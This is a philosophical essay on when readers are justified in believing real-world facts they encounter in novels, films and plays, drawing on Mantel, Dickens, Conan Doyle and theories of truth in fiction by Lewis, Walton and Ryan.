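# When it is rational to learn real facts from fiction

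## What does it mean to learn a fact from a story?

Novels, films and plays mix invented people and events with claims about the real world, such as when a battle took place, what symptoms a disease causes or what people ate. Audiences often believe some of those claims, and philosophers disagree about when such a belief counts as learning. In *Learning from Fiction*, Currie, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) say that people have hoped for a very long time that fiction educates them, perhaps for as long as they have feared that it misleads them. They add that systematic argument about whether fiction educates is fairly recent, and that the idea of testing it with experiments is newer still.

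Suppose a reader who knows almost nothing about Tudor England finishes *Bring Up the Bodies*, one of Hilary Mantel's three novels about Henry VIII's minister Thomas Cromwell. She now believes that the Crown tried and executed Anne Boleyn on charges including treason. She has also picked up a custom or two, such as how the royal household travelled, and she thinks that Boleyn was malign. She may feel equally sure of all these beliefs.

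Currie and colleagues think that a reader of Mantel has much better reason to believe in the trial than in Boleyn's malice. Historical novelists normally keep to the known major events of their period, and Mantel has said that she tries to "closely track the historical record", so it is reasonable to believe that the trial happened. The record is equivocal about Boleyn's character, and Mantel, like other historical novelists, claims the right to speculate about motive. Her portrait might be accurate, but a reader who accepted it would arguably not have a reliably true belief.

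Period detail in historical fiction can be wrong, though readers tend to assume that the writer looked it up. In the television drama *The Tudors*, the royal family rides in wheeled carriages, but as Hazlett and Mag Uidhir (2011) point out in *Unrealistic Fictions*, English royalty did not travel that way until the seventeenth century. They treat the error as a small flaw, which is reasonable when judging a historical drama, but it matters more to a viewer who wants to know how the Tudors travelled. So it makes more sense to ask whether the audience is entitled to believe a particular claim than whether a novel or series is trustworthy as a whole.

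Facts are only part of what people say they learn from fiction. Currie and colleagues also mention skills, sharper capacities and new experiences, none of which reduces neatly to a change of belief. They also warn against requiring a new belief to be strictly true before it counts as learning. Someone who stops believing the earth is flat and comes to believe it is a sphere has learned a good deal, although the earth is not strictly a sphere. Sceptics have never denied that readers can learn facts about the work itself, and reading a novel may be the best way to find out what is in it.

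### Four attitudes to one claim

In the hospital drama *ER* (1994–2009), cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) revives patients more often than not. Hazlett and Mag Uidhir put the real success rate at little more than 5 per cent. A viewer can imagine, as she watches, that CPR usually works. She can believe that it usually works in the world of *ER*, or in philosophers' terms, that this claim is "true in the story" or "fictionally true". She can also believe that it usually works in real hospitals, but she cannot know this, because it is false.

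Readers have one of these attitudes without the other more often than one might expect. In *Gulliver's Travels*, Gulliver surely has internal organs, yet a reader can follow the whole book without imagining them. Another reader may imagine him with blue eyes although, as far as Friend knows in *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, Swift never specified their colour, so nothing makes it true in the story that they are blue. In a 2006 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, the philosopher Kendall Walton likewise says that a person may recognise that something is true in a story without imagining it, or imagine something that she does not take to be true there.

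Believing a claim about a story is also separate from believing it about the world. Walton (1994), in *Morals in Fiction and Fictional Morality*, describes a medieval storyteller who has a character recover from a disease after bloodletting and expects listeners to assume that the treatment worked. Modern readers know that bloodletting is useless, but Walton suggests that they may well prefer to go along with the teller, since otherwise the story may lose its point. On this reading, bloodletting cures disease in the story, and readers can accept that without changing their views about medicine.

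### When a true belief is not knowledge

A true belief is not always knowledge. Suppose a woman reads in her horoscope that she will hear from an old friend. She believes it, and the friend calls. Her belief was true, but hardly anyone would say that the horoscope gave her knowledge. The traditional explanation is that she lacked *justification*, meaning rational grounds for the belief. On that view, knowledge is justified true belief.

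Most philosophers now think this is incomplete, because a person can have good grounds for a belief and still be right by accident. In an example from *Fiction as a defeater* (Stokke 2025), Sue hates her boss and wants to damage the boss's reputation, so she makes up a claim that the boss moved funds illegally and tells it to Bob. Bob has no reason to distrust Sue, so he is justified in believing her. By coincidence, the boss did move funds illegally. Bob's belief is true and justified, but he does not know it, because Sue would have told him the same thing if the boss were honest.

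Many philosophers have therefore looked to *reliability*, a feature of the process by which someone forms a belief. A reliable process can occasionally produce a false belief, but when it produces a true one, its truth is not an accident. The idea suits fiction well because novelists make up much of what they write, and a made-up sentence can match the facts by luck, as Sue's did.

It also explains the difference between Boleyn's trial and Boleyn's malice. If there had been no trial, a novelist committed to the known events would very probably not have written one. But if Boleyn had been kinder, and the record just as equivocal about her, Mantel could have written the same character. The reader's belief in the trial depends on the facts through the author's research, while the belief in Boleyn's malice depends mostly on what the author imagined. Even if a historian later proved that Boleyn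 was malicious, the belief the reader took from the novel would be no more secure.

### Import, export and Gendler's two routes

Three terms help describe how facts get into and out of a story. A *background claim* is something a story states or presupposes about the real world, such as a date or a medical fact, that is not part of its invented plot. To *import* a claim is to treat it as true in the story because it is true in reality, or because one believes it is. To *export* a claim is to believe it is true in reality because it is true in the story.

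Authors and readers both import facts from the real world into a story. A reader does this when she assumes that Frodo Baggins needs food, water and air, though not, as Hazlett and Mag Uidhir observe, that he has a bank account. An author does it when she builds a real custom or name into a scene. Mantel's *Wolf Hall* opens with a man called Walter kicking and shouting at his son, Thomas Cromwell. Cromwell's father really was called Walter, so the name is a background claim even though it appears in a dramatised fight. Nothing in the text distinguishes the real name from the dramatisation around it. The novel's portrayal of Boleyn's character is even harder to classify, because it concerns a real person but is largely Mantel's invention.

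In this debate, the terms "import" and "export" are usually traced to the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler's article *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* (2000). In *Recent Debates on Learning from Fiction*, García-Carpintero (2016) credits her with the idea that where convention lets truths about the world into a story (import), it also lets readers, in some genres, infer truths about the world from the story (export). Gendler was working on a different problem, which was why readers who accept talking mice balk when an author presents infanticide as morally right. Her answer was that they feel asked to export a way of looking at the world that they do not want.

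Walton often gets some of the credit for import, but that credit needs qualifying because he supplied rules for deciding what is true in a story. In the 1994 essay, he describes the best known, his Reality Principle, as construing fictional worlds to be as much like the real one as the work's direct indications allow. The principle does not justify believing anything about the real world, although Walton accepts in the same essay that a historical novel may aim, among other things, to inform its readers. Semeijn (2023), in *Common Belief and Make-believe*, describes his discussion as one about import, but the two principles she quotes verbatim from him concern what is "fictional", and neither contains the word "import". Usage of the term remains unsettled. Gutzmann and Turgay (2023), in *Fictional Import*, use it for both directions, so they treat what Gendler calls export as import from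 fiction to reality.

Gendler described two ways of exporting. In the one she calls "narrative as clearinghouse", the reader takes from the story what the storyteller has "intentionally and consciously imported" and adds it to her beliefs, much as she would if someone had told her. Gendler's examples include whaling practices in nineteenth-century New England and the distance of a village from London. Stokke's example is a reader of *Crime and Punishment* who learns that common people in nineteenth-century Russia drank their tea from a glass, not a cup.

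The other way is "narrative as factory", in which the reader exports something "whose truth becomes apparent as a result of thinking about the story itself". Gendler compares the gain to what people learn by building a model. A reader of *A Christmas Carol* might conclude from Scrooge's life that greed leads to unhappiness, rather than accept this as information that Dickens looked up and passed on.

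David Lewis, whose work on truth in fiction dates from 1978, offered an explanation of how thinking about an invented miser could support a belief about real ones. García-Carpintero connects this explanation with Gendler's factory. People who have lived for a while have plenty of evidence they have never used. A story in which some proposition is obviously true leads the reader to ask whether it is also true of the real world, and sometimes she finds that she had the evidence all along. Lewis added that fiction cannot replace that evidence. The reader of Dickens therefore relies on her own experience of people, which Dickens gets her to consult. Someone who has never been to Russia has no such experience of Russian tea, so she has to rely on Dostoyevsky.

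The two routes therefore fail in different ways. Clearinghouse learning fails when the author was mistaken, or when the reader takes an invention for an imported fact. Factory learning fails when the reader has too little experience to test the idea, or when likeable characters make an outlook attractive without giving it any real support, a tactic that Currie and colleagues discuss.

Learning from some stories takes both routes at once. The film *Fail Safe* (1964) purports to show how an accidental nuclear attack on the Soviet Union could happen despite the control measures at US bomber command. A viewer uses the film as a factory if she reasons through the plot and concludes that nuclear war is likelier than she had thought. But her reasoning starts from the film's depiction of the controls, which she has to take on trust. Currie and colleagues report wide agreement that the film gets the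 procedures wrong, and good reasoning cannot make up for that error.

### What readers do and what they may do

Psychologists can study whether audiences absorb claims from stories, but whether audiences are entitled to believe those claims is a separate question about justification. Hazlett and Mag Uidhir cite studies suggesting that people who watch hospital dramas are much more inclined than other people to overrate CPR. These studies are evidence about what viewers do and don't show whether those viewers were careless.

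On Hazlett and Mag Uidhir's account, viewers who believed what *ER* showed about CPR may have been warranted in doing so. *ER* is a realistic hospital drama, and its audience can normally expect it to match reality about medicine, so a viewer with no independent reason for doubt is warranted in believing what it shows. Hazlett and Mag Uidhir say that a fiction "invites" a belief when its audience has warrant for it, whether or not the writers intended the belief or any viewer forms it. A viewer could therefore be warranted in believing something false. Stokke would disagree, since he holds that a statement in a work of fiction never justifies a belief without further evidence.

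People also absorb things that they know they have no justification for believing. Walton remarks that advertisers and propagandists can nudge people towards a belief by getting them to imagine holding it. He also says that he might avoid a historical novel he knew to be inaccurate while preparing for a history examination, for fear that it would muddle what he knew. He thinks the novel might affect him even though he would have no justification for relying on it and no intention of doing so. Readers can also fail to form beliefs that they are entitled to, as when a reader is so suspicious of novelists that she refuses to believe in Boleyn's trial.

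Still, how readers form beliefs has some bearing on what it is rational for them to believe, because reliability depends on the reader as well as the author. García-Carpintero notes a worry, based on some experimental results, that readers are too credulous. Such credulity would matter even when the resulting beliefs are true. If Mantel's reader would have believed anything in the novel about Boleyn, the malice as readily as the trial, then Mantel's research made the sentence about the trial reliable, but the reader did nothing to distinguish it from the rest.

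## Can fiction be a source of knowledge at all?

Literary cognitivism is the view that literary fiction can give readers knowledge or understanding of the real world. Harold's *Literary Cognitivism* suggests that a humanistic education rests on this view, since schools and universities give literature a central place that they often deny to music and painting. Philosophers have disputed the view since Plato. One difficulty is that cognitivists make claims of very different strength under the same name.

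### Weak and strong cognitivism

The weak claim is that some readers get some knowledge of the world from some works of fiction. Plumer (2020), in *Is There Such a Thing as Literary Cognition?*, thinks no one should disagree with that. He thinks the history in historical novels and the science in science fiction are enough to establish it, though he admits that readers may have trouble separating the facts from what is invented.

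The strong claim, which Plumer takes from the philosopher Mitchell Green, is that readers can learn about the world from a literary work "in a way that depends crucially on its being fictional". Plumer takes this to mean that any explanation of how a reader came to know something from the work has to mention that it is fiction, although she might have learned the same thing some other way. Green does not defend the even stronger claim that only fiction could have taught her.

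Learning from *Bring Up the Bodies* that the Crown tried Anne Boleyn supports only weak cognitivism, not the strong kind. The reader learns it because Mantel did not make it up, and she could have learned it in the same way from a biography. Plumer finds better candidates among stories whose invented premise helps readers learn. Robert Harris's novel *Fatherland* is set in a 1964 in which Germany has won the Second World War in Europe. Historians sometimes ask what might have happened to understand what did, because a claim about causes is largely a claim about what would have followed if things had gone differently. A novelist who knew the period well could teach something by the same method, and the invention would then be essential to what readers learned. But historians can also speculate in this way, and they have the facts and standards of evidence to do it better.

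In *Engaging with Works of Fiction*, Huemer (2019) finds the insistence on fictionality too narrow, since a work might teach through its style or narrative structure, which it could share with a memoir.

### Four objections

Huemer borrows names from the philosopher Noël Carroll for three common arguments against cognitivism. With their premises written out, they go roughly like this:

- The no-evidence argument. Nobody knows a thing without evidence for it. Novelists are free to invent, so the appearance of a claim in a novel is not evidence that the claim is true. A reader who has only the novel to go on therefore does not know it.
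- The no-argument argument. A reader without evidence of her own could still come to know a general claim if the author argued for it from premises she accepts. Novelists rarely do so. They present a single case, which they have made up, and leave the general claim without support.
- The banality argument. What a reader takes from a novel is either specific to its characters or true of people in general. If it is specific to the characters, it is not knowledge of the real world. If it is general enough to hold of real people, she knew it already.

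Jerome Stolnitz made the points about both evidence and banality in *On the Cognitive Triviality of Art* (1992). Slugan (2024) explains in *What Counts as (Evidence of) Narrow Aesthetic Cognitivism* that Stolnitz contrasts novelists with historians and scientists, who have established procedures for showing that what they say is true. Novelists mix truth with invention and give readers no way to separate the two. The lesson that greed leads to unhappiness is a fair example of banality, since most adults have heard it before they read *A Christmas Carol*.

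Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen object on other grounds in *Truth, Fiction, and Literature* (1994). On Harold's account, they argue that a work's literary value depends on how the author presents its theme and how much that theme matters to people, and that asking whether a statement about the theme is true is a different activity from appreciating the work as literature. A reader of *Lolita* can follow the theme of self-delusion through the novel without asking whether self-delusion is a necessary part of human relationships. If she starts looking for evidence on that question, she has stopped reading the book as literature. They conclude that truth is no part of literary value.

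Lamarque and Olsen can therefore accept that people learn from novels. Harold says that, on this sort of view, learning from a novel is like using a hardback as a paperweight, which works well enough but has nothing to do with why the book is good. The no-evidence and no-argument arguments go further, because if they are sound, a novel on its own gives nobody knowledge, however many true beliefs readers take from it. Someone who accepts only the banality argument can grant that readers know the truths in question, but must say they learned nothing important by reading.

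Peter Kivy replies to Lamarque and Olsen that there is no separate kind of literary value to which truth could be irrelevant. He says that most serious readers read novels for the story, and that this doesn't stop them from also caring whether things are really so. Whether truth bears on literary value matters a good deal to critics, but it doesn't affect whether Mantel's reader has good reason to believe that Boleyn was tried.

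### Novels as thought experiments

The usual reply to the no-evidence and no-argument arguments is that novels can work as thought experiments, imagined cases that people work through to find out what follows. A favourite example is Galileo's. If heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down. But the two together weigh more than the heavy one alone, so they should also fall faster. The supposition leads to a contradiction, and no physical experiment is needed to find it. Catherine Elgin argues that if scientists can gain knowledge this way, readers can gain it from fiction. Huemer reports that she cites Jane Austen's preference for writing about "three or four families in a country village", a setting small enough to bring out features of ordinary life and moral character.

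Carroll's example is *The Third Man*, Graham Greene's story about a man who discovers that his friend has been selling diluted penicillin. Someone who thinks loyalty to a friend should always come before loyalty to a cause may find herself wanting the man to help the police. She then has a counterexample to her principle. It counts even though Greene invented the friend, because a principle about what people ought to do has to hold in possible cases as well as actual ones.

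On this view the reader supplies the evidence, much as in Gendler's factory. Harold describes Carroll's account as "maieutic", a term from Socrates's comparison of himself to a midwife. Kivy adds that readers can treat a novel's general ideas as live hypotheses and test them against their own experience and what other people tell them. He counts the breaks between sittings, and the weeks after finishing the book, as part of reading it.

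The comparison between fiction and thought experiments has limits. Huemer points out that a good thought experiment is lean and unambiguous and usually comes with an explicit claim, while readers value novels for their detail and their openness to competing interpretations. The comparison suits a short story such as Jorge Luis Borges's *Pierre Menard, Author of the Quixote*, whose narrator defends a clear thesis about what makes two texts different works, but it does not suit most long novels. Plumer thinks the two forms have conflicting requirements, since the directness that makes a thought experiment convincing tends to make a story didactic.

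Even a novel that fits the model can leave the reader relying on the author. Green reads Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an argument against hedonistic utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best arrangement is the one that produces the most pleasure. On this reading, members of a society organised on that doctrine would lack freedom of thought and the ability to reflect critically on their surroundings. Life there would be intolerable to anyone who still had those capacities, so the doctrine is wrong about how to achieve happiness. The argument depends heavily on the claim that such a society would destroy freedom of thought. Huxley invented the society, and a reader who accepts the claim because his depiction is vivid has no answer to the no-evidence argument. To answer it, she has to judge for herself whether the doctrine would have that result.

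Gregory Currie, who argues for modesty about learning from fiction in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), doubts that long novels that work on the emotions make reliable thought experiments. Experiments on much shorter cases give this doubt some support. Jones (2019), in *The Paradox of Fact from Fiction*, cites findings that people's verdicts on philosophers' brief imaginary cases varied with the order of the cases, the cleanliness of the room and the size of the type, though he notes that these findings are controversial. If irrelevant details can sway a verdict on a case a few lines long, they have far more opportunity to do so in a novel. A reader may side with a character because the narrator is charming, and she will find it hard to tell which feature of the story produced her verdict. Carroll had argued that if thought experiments are a good enough source of knowledge for philosophy, literature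 should be too. Jones replies that the same comparison makes literature a poor source if thought experiments are a poor one.

### Moral perception and understanding

Thought experiments help less against the banality argument, since a reader might work through a whole novel and arrive at a platitude. Martha Nussbaum answers it better by arguing that the platitude leaves out what the reader gained. She says that Dickens's *Hard Times* makes readers acknowledge workers as people with "complex loves and aspirations and a rich inner world". Most readers would have agreed with that general statement before they opened the book, but Dickens gives them practice in noticing particular things about particular people, which a one-line summary cannot.

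If Nussbaum is right, though, the benefit does not seem to depend on fiction. Plumer observes that Dickens worked in a factory as a boy, and that readers get the same thing from *Hard Times* however much of it comes from his own life. Nussbaum herself allows that some biographies and histories can provide the same benefit. Primo Levi's memoir of a Nazi camp, *If This Is a Man*, may even affect readers more strongly because it is true. So training in moral perception answers the charge of banality, but it supports only weak cognitivism.

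Readers can also feel they have gained an insight when they have not. William Styron, a white novelist, narrated *The Confessions of Nat Turner* (1967) in the voice of the man who led a slave rebellion in Virginia in 1831. Harold thinks a reader might learn from it how even kindness can be cruel under slavery. He also reports the criticism that white readers would come away falsely believing that they understood what it had been like to be enslaved. They could not detect this mistake from the experience of reading alone.

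Other cognitivists say that we should look to fiction for understanding instead of knowledge. In this debate, knowledge usually means knowing that a particular statement is true, while understanding means something more like seeing how things fit together or noticing what one had overlooked. Elgin complains that philosophers picture people gathering information "in the way that squirrels gather nuts". As Huemer explains her view, people also make progress when they reorganise the concepts they already have and so notice what they had missed. For example, someone who has seen *King Lear* may have learned no new fact, but she may be slower to mistake an extravagant declaration of love for real love.

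This reply is weak because almost anything can count as understanding if the word is used loosely enough. Harold warns that as cognitivists broaden what they mean by knowledge, their claim becomes more plausible but less significant. Understanding also still requires evidence. The playgoer's new suspicion is mistaken if most people who make extravagant declarations mean them, and the play cannot show how many do. The reply is also of little use to a reader who wants facts. In *The Cognitive Dimension*, Gracyk describes the philosophers who give this reply, often called neo-cognitivists, as defending art's cognitive value by separating it from the teaching of facts.

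### The demand for justification

The no-evidence argument applies to ordinary factual sentences as well as to themes. Köppe and Langkau, in *Fiction, Self-Knowledge and Knowledge of the Self*, illustrate it with Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which places the town of Maycomb "some twenty miles east of Finch's Landing". Lee may have checked some of her geography carefully, and she certainly invented some of it. The sceptic says that a reader can learn something from another person only if that person knows it and the reader has sufficient reason to think them reliable. Lee's readers cannot tell which of her sentences, if any, she means as genuine assertions, so they have no justification for believing what she writes about where a town is, even where she happens to be right.

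Köppe had answered this sceptic in a 2008 book. He argued that readers can check a novelist's claims in the same ways they check anyone else's, above all against their background knowledge. He concluded that it is no harder to justify a belief based on fiction than one based on what other people say.

Köppe and Langkau then compare fiction with the *New York Times*. Even an excellent newspaper gives its readers a report and not the facts themselves, so a sceptic who rejects novels on that ground has to reject newspapers too. If the sceptic accepts that people can learn from newspapers, they say, then the two sources are "pretty much on a par". That does not follow, because although both sources can be wrong, one may be wrong far more often, and a newspaper's editors check its reports in a way that nobody has to check a novel. Slugan reports a similar argument from Berys Gaut, who notes that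 frauds such as the forged Hitler diaries also get past the people whose job is to check. Gaut is right that checking sometimes fails, but this does not show that it gives newspaper readers no advantage.

Jones takes the sceptic more seriously and asks what could supply the missing justification. He finds only two possibilities. The reader either gets her evidence from outside the story or has good reason to think that the story's world resembles the real one in the relevant respect.

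His example of outside evidence is Geraldine Brooks's novel *Caleb's Crossing*, about the first Native American graduate of Harvard. After reading it, he believed that Harvard originally had an "Indian School" and that the Puritans often drank small beer for breakfast. On his account, he did not know either of these things until he became curious and looked them up in the work of experts, which gave him the justification for believing them.

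Jones says that readers seldom look for such evidence, but they sometimes come across it anyway. A person who reads in an Oscar Wilde story that Tartars drink mare's milk may later see someone milking a horse on television. She now has justification, but she would have seen the programme whether or not she had read Wilde, so Jones is reluctant to say that the story taught her anything. Or she may remember that horses are large mammals and that large mammals produce a lot of milk for their young, and work out that people could live partly on mare's milk. She has then learned something by reading, but only because she already knew these facts about mammals. She has also learned only that people could drink mare's milk, and would need more evidence to know that Tartars did.

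Resemblance looks more promising, because a reader who could rely on it would not have to check each claim. Jhumpa Lahiri's *The Lowland* depicts political radicals in India around 1970. If its account matches the historical record in many respects, that is some reason to believe it in others, such as its suggestion that the police sometimes executed dissidents without trial. But a reader has to know a lot about the period to tell how well the novel matches it. Jones notes that a reader who knows more has less to learn from the novel, and that the most exotic settings, where she has most to learn, are the hardest to check.

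A reader might instead trust the author, but Jones is doubtful about this, because authors want to hold their readers' interest and nobody requires them to be experts. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, a killer uses a snake trained to obey a whistle, which is impossible. Jones had found William Kennedy's novels such a good guide to the history of Albany, New York, that he carried them around the city. But when he asked Kennedy what a novelist may alter, Kennedy told him, "In fiction, you can change anything."

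Jones assumes that a reader must be aware of the evidence for her belief. Many philosophers are less strict and think it is enough that a reliable process produced the belief, even if the reader cannot say why it is reliable. Jones replies that it is unclear which process has to be reliable. Reading fiction in general is not a reliable way to learn about history. Reading one particular true sentence in Mantel always produces a true belief, but that is too narrow to count as a process. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It arises for newspapers and eyesight as much as for novels, so it is no special reason to distrust fiction. But anyone who defends a reader's belief as reliable has to specify which authors she may rely on, and for what kinds of claim.

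### Plain facts

Many cognitivists would think that learning ordinary facts from fiction is too minor to deserve much discussion. David Davies has called the factual case uncontroversial and uninteresting, but Stokke disagrees. Harold says that detailed historical claims don't usually interest cognitivists, who prefer truths of deeper human significance. Wieland (2024), in *Escaping Fiction*, finds it quite reasonable to form beliefs about sixteenth-century politics from *Wolf Hall*, or about Glasgow in the 1980s from Douglas Stuart's novel *Shuggie Bain*, though not about Cromwell's private conversations. But she considers the reader who had never heard of Cromwell one of the less interesting cases.

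The factual case is uncontroversial only as an example of weak cognitivism, since hardly anyone doubts that some reader has learned a date from a novel. This doesn't show that a particular reader knows a particular date, and the standard defences of fiction don't help to show it. A reader can't use thought experiments or moral sensitivity to find out whether the Tudors had wheeled carriages, and understanding doesn't make up for getting the date wrong. If she knows nothing about Tudor transport, she also lacks the background knowledge that Köppe would have her use to check what she reads.

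The reader needs a reason to think that the author has kept to the facts on the point in question. Currie offers one in *Imagining and Knowing*. According to Slugan, he holds that readers expect a novelist to depart from the truth only where this helps the story. Little in *War and Peace* would change if the Russian aristocrats broke into Italian instead of French, so readers infer that real ones spoke French. This inference is only as reliable as authors are in meeting that expectation, and Slugan points to exceptions. Romans in Hollywood epics speak English, and police officers in American television dramas look like models. The rule is also easy to misapply. *Our Mutual Friend* opens with a man who makes his living from corpses in the Thames, the kind of dramatic detail that should make readers cautious. Currie admits that when he first read the novel he wrongly believed that there had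 been such a trade.

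## How do readers decide what is true in a story?

Stories leave nearly everything about their worlds unsaid. Voltaire never says that Candide has blood in his veins, but readers know he does. Friend, who uses this example, points out that readers also reject things a text does say. Readers conclude that Huck Finn is doing right when he helps Jim escape from slavery, though Huck believes he is sinning. Humbert Humbert presents Lolita as his willing partner, and readers conclude that he is lying or deluded.

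A reader has to decide what is true in a story before she can export anything from it. Most philosophers start from the story's *basic truths*, which the text itself establishes, such as that Sherlock Holmes is a detective. They then look for a rule for working out what else is true in the story. Under the best-known rules, the reader fills in the rest using either facts about the real world or what people believed about it when the author wrote.

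### Lewis's nearest worlds

Many of these rules go back to Lewis's *Truth in fiction* (1978). Lewis relied on possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Some are more like ours than others. For example, a world where Napoleon won at Waterloo is much more like ours than a world without gravity.

Lewis observed that a storyteller pretends to report things he knows. So he considered the possible worlds where someone tells the same story, word for word, and knows it to be true. Under what Lewis called Analysis 1, a claim is true in the story if and only if some such world where the claim holds is more like our world, overall, than any such world where it fails.

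Conan Doyle never says whether Holmes lives nearer to Paddington or Waterloo Station. Holmes lives on Baker Street, which in real London is nearer to Paddington. Putting him nearer to Waterloo would mean moving a street or a station as well as adding a detective to the city, and nothing in the stories requires such a move. So it is true in the stories that he lives nearer to Paddington.

The requirement that the teller knows the facts answers an objection from the philosopher Saul Kripke. A real detective might, by coincidence, have done everything that Holmes does, and Doyle's stories would still be fiction. Lewis (1983) replies in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* that even then, Doyle would not have got his stories from someone who knew about those deeds.

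Analysis 2 instead measures likeness from the worlds that match the shared beliefs of the community where the story originated. The narrative theorist Marie-Laure Ryan gives an example in *Possible Worlds and Cognition*: there are no computers in *Little Red Riding Hood*, because the people who first told it lived before computers were invented.

No possible world fits a story that contradicts itself, so on Lewis's formula everything would be true in it. Watson's war wound, for example, is in his shoulder in one passage and in his leg in another. In the postscripts, Lewis divides such a story into consistent parts and counts a claim as true in the whole if it is true in any part. So it is true in the story that Watson was wounded in the shoulder, and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not true that he had both wounds. Badura and Berto, in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief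 Revision*, handle these stories by adding impossible worlds to Analysis 2.

### Minimal departure

Ryan had named the basic idea the principle of minimal departure in *Fiction, Non-Factuals, and the Principle of Minimal Departure* (1980). Under this principle, readers take a story's world to be like the real one except where the work indicates otherwise. She now presents it as a new name for Lewis's two analyses. Readers of *Madame Bovary* assume that Charles Bovary has two legs, because most people do and Flaubert would have mentioned a missing leg.

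The principle applies to fantastic stories too. In Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, Gregor Samsa turns into an insect, so readers imagine him with six legs and able to climb walls. They do not assume that insects in general can talk. Ryan remarks in *Gradual or Binary* that even *Snow White* presupposes that apples are edible and that poison kills.

Some critics have proposed the opposite principle for very strange works, that readers expect them to differ from reality as much as possible. Ryan replies that this would give readers no basis for filling in the story. She asks what is most different from an insect, and offers a cow, a rainbow and the square root of minus one as candidates.

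Ryan finds a dispute about her principle in *Don Quixote*. An innkeeper asks Quixote to pay for his lodging, but Quixote has no money because he has never read of a knight errant who carried any. The innkeeper answers that writers of chivalric romances left money out because it was too obvious to mention. Ryan thinks the innkeeper reasons correctly about any story with inns, but she doubts that chivalric romances have inns, since they rarely mention bodily needs. Readers also rely on what they know of a genre, so she lets other stories in the same genre contribute to the background.

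### Walton's two principles

In *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), Walton discussed several "principles of generation", his term for rules that yield further truths in a story from its basic ones. He did not think that these were truths about some other world. As Friend, in *Fictionality in Imagined Worlds*, explains, a claim is true in a story on his account when readers are supposed to imagine it. His two best-known principles can be written as follows, where *p* stands for all the basic truths together and *q* for some further claim:

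- The Reality Principle: *q* is true in the story if and only if *q* would be true if *p* were true.
- The Mutual Belief Principle: *q* is true in the story if and only if people in the author's society mutually believed that *q* would be true if *p* were true.

Both formulas contain a counterfactual, a statement about what would be true if something else were true. To apply the Reality Principle, a reader holds the basic truths fixed, changes as little else about the real world as possible, and asks what else is true in the resulting world. The opening of Jane Austen's *Emma* establishes that there is a woman called Emma Woodhouse who is "handsome, clever, and rich". No such woman existed, so the reader has to add her, but this requires no change to human anatomy. Emma therefore has arms and legs.

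Walton argued for the Mutual Belief Principle with a story from a society where everyone thinks the earth is flat. Sailors travel far out to sea, and the teller says nothing about the shape of the earth. The Reality Principle implies that the earth in the story is round, so the sailors are in no danger of falling off. The Mutual Belief Principle implies that there is a precipice somewhere ahead, as the teller and his audience take for granted.

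### The snake and the bell rope

The two principles also seem to disagree about Conan Doyle's "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", the story whose trained snake Jones called impossible. Holmes suspects that Dr Roylott killed Julia Stoner by sending a venomous snake through a ventilator and down a bell rope into her bedroom. In LitCharts' plot summary, Holmes and Watson wait there in the dark until they hear a hiss, and Holmes beats at the rope with his cane. They then hear a scream from Roylott's room and find him with the snake around his head.

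In 1970 Carl Gans objected to this solution in a *Scientific American* article about how snakes move. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) quotes the passage. Gans took the snake to be a Russell's viper, which is not a constrictor and so, he said, cannot bunch up and extend its body in the way needed to climb a rope. He concluded that either the snake reached the victim by some other route or the case remains open.

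Lewis notes that the story "never quite says that Holmes was right". If so, the basic truths include the death, the rope, the snake and the fact that Holmes gave his explanation, but not that it is correct. A world where Holmes makes a mistake is closer to ours than one where vipers have different bodies. So the Reality Principle implies that the snake did not climb the rope and Holmes was wrong.

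Under the Mutual Belief Principle, the answer depends on what Doyle's contemporaries believed. If they all took it for granted that such a snake could climb a rope, then in the story it did, and Holmes solved the case. This is surely closer to how most people read the story. It also means that snakes in Holmes's world can do something real snakes cannot, so a reader who assumes the story is right about snakes will be misled.

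A supporter of the Reality Principle can reach the same verdict by counting more truths as basic. In *Fictional truth*, a defence of the principle, the basic truths include everything the author communicates, directly or by implication. Detective stories usually imply that the detective's final explanation is correct. If this one does, the snake's climb is a basic truth, and the reader has to accept it however much the snake's anatomy must differ from a real snake's. The same reasoning applies to Walton's sailors, since their storyteller implies that the earth is flat. The disagreement between the two principles therefore depends on how much the text has already settled.

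The answer also depends on the snake's species, which is uncertain. Holmes calls it a "swamp adder", but according to the annotations at Owl Eyes, no such animal exists, and herpetologists have suggested the Indian cobra as the closest match. The San Diego Natural History Museum argues that an adult Russell's viper, at four or five pounds, would be too heavy to balance on Roylott's head as the story describes. If Doyle invented the species, readers should assume it has the abilities of the real snakes it most resembles, and Gans's objection holds only if those snakes cannot climb ropes either. Few readers know enough about snakes to work this out.

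### Where the Reality Principle fails

Walton himself called the Reality Principle "seriously inadequate", and Friend reports wide agreement that it cannot cover every case. If a dragon appears in a tale about knights, readers should imagine that it breathes fire unless the tale indicates otherwise. But nothing in reality breathes fire, so a world where the dragon doesn't breathe fire is closer to ours. Similarly, zombies in traditional films cannot run, but nobody could discover this by asking what the real world would be like if the dead walked.

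Lewis's answer in the postscripts is to let the audience combine stories. People who read about a dragon called Scrulch are playing the same game of make-believe as people who read other dragon stories. In the nearest world where all those stories are honest history, Scrulch breathes fire, even if there is little about it in his own story. García-Carpintero argues in *Truth in Fiction Reprised* that Lewis's account can resist the standard objections if philosophers develop it in this way. This solution works only for readers who know the genre, because a newcomer would not know which real-world facts its conventions had replaced.

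Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* raises a different problem. James intended a ghost story, but on an influential Freudian reading the narrator is sexually repressed and imagines the ghosts. The Reality Principle seems to make the Freudian reading correct, because deluded people exist and ghosts do not. But critics have long argued about this from the text, and it would be odd if they could settle the question simply by noting that there are no ghosts.

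Even a small invention leaves open a good deal about the rest of a story's world. In *Things Fall Apart*, Chinua Achebe places an invented village, Umuofia, west of the real Nigerian city of Onitsha, and the region could have accommodated it in many equally realistic ways. Some premises are so strange that it is hard to say what would follow from them. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, intelligent mice have created the earth as a supercomputer, and a spaceship can pass through every point in every universe at once. Friend thinks that if all this were true, it would be rash to assume that human psychology was still the same. Yet nobody could follow the novel without assuming that its hero, Arthur Dent, gets confused and frightened for the usual reasons.

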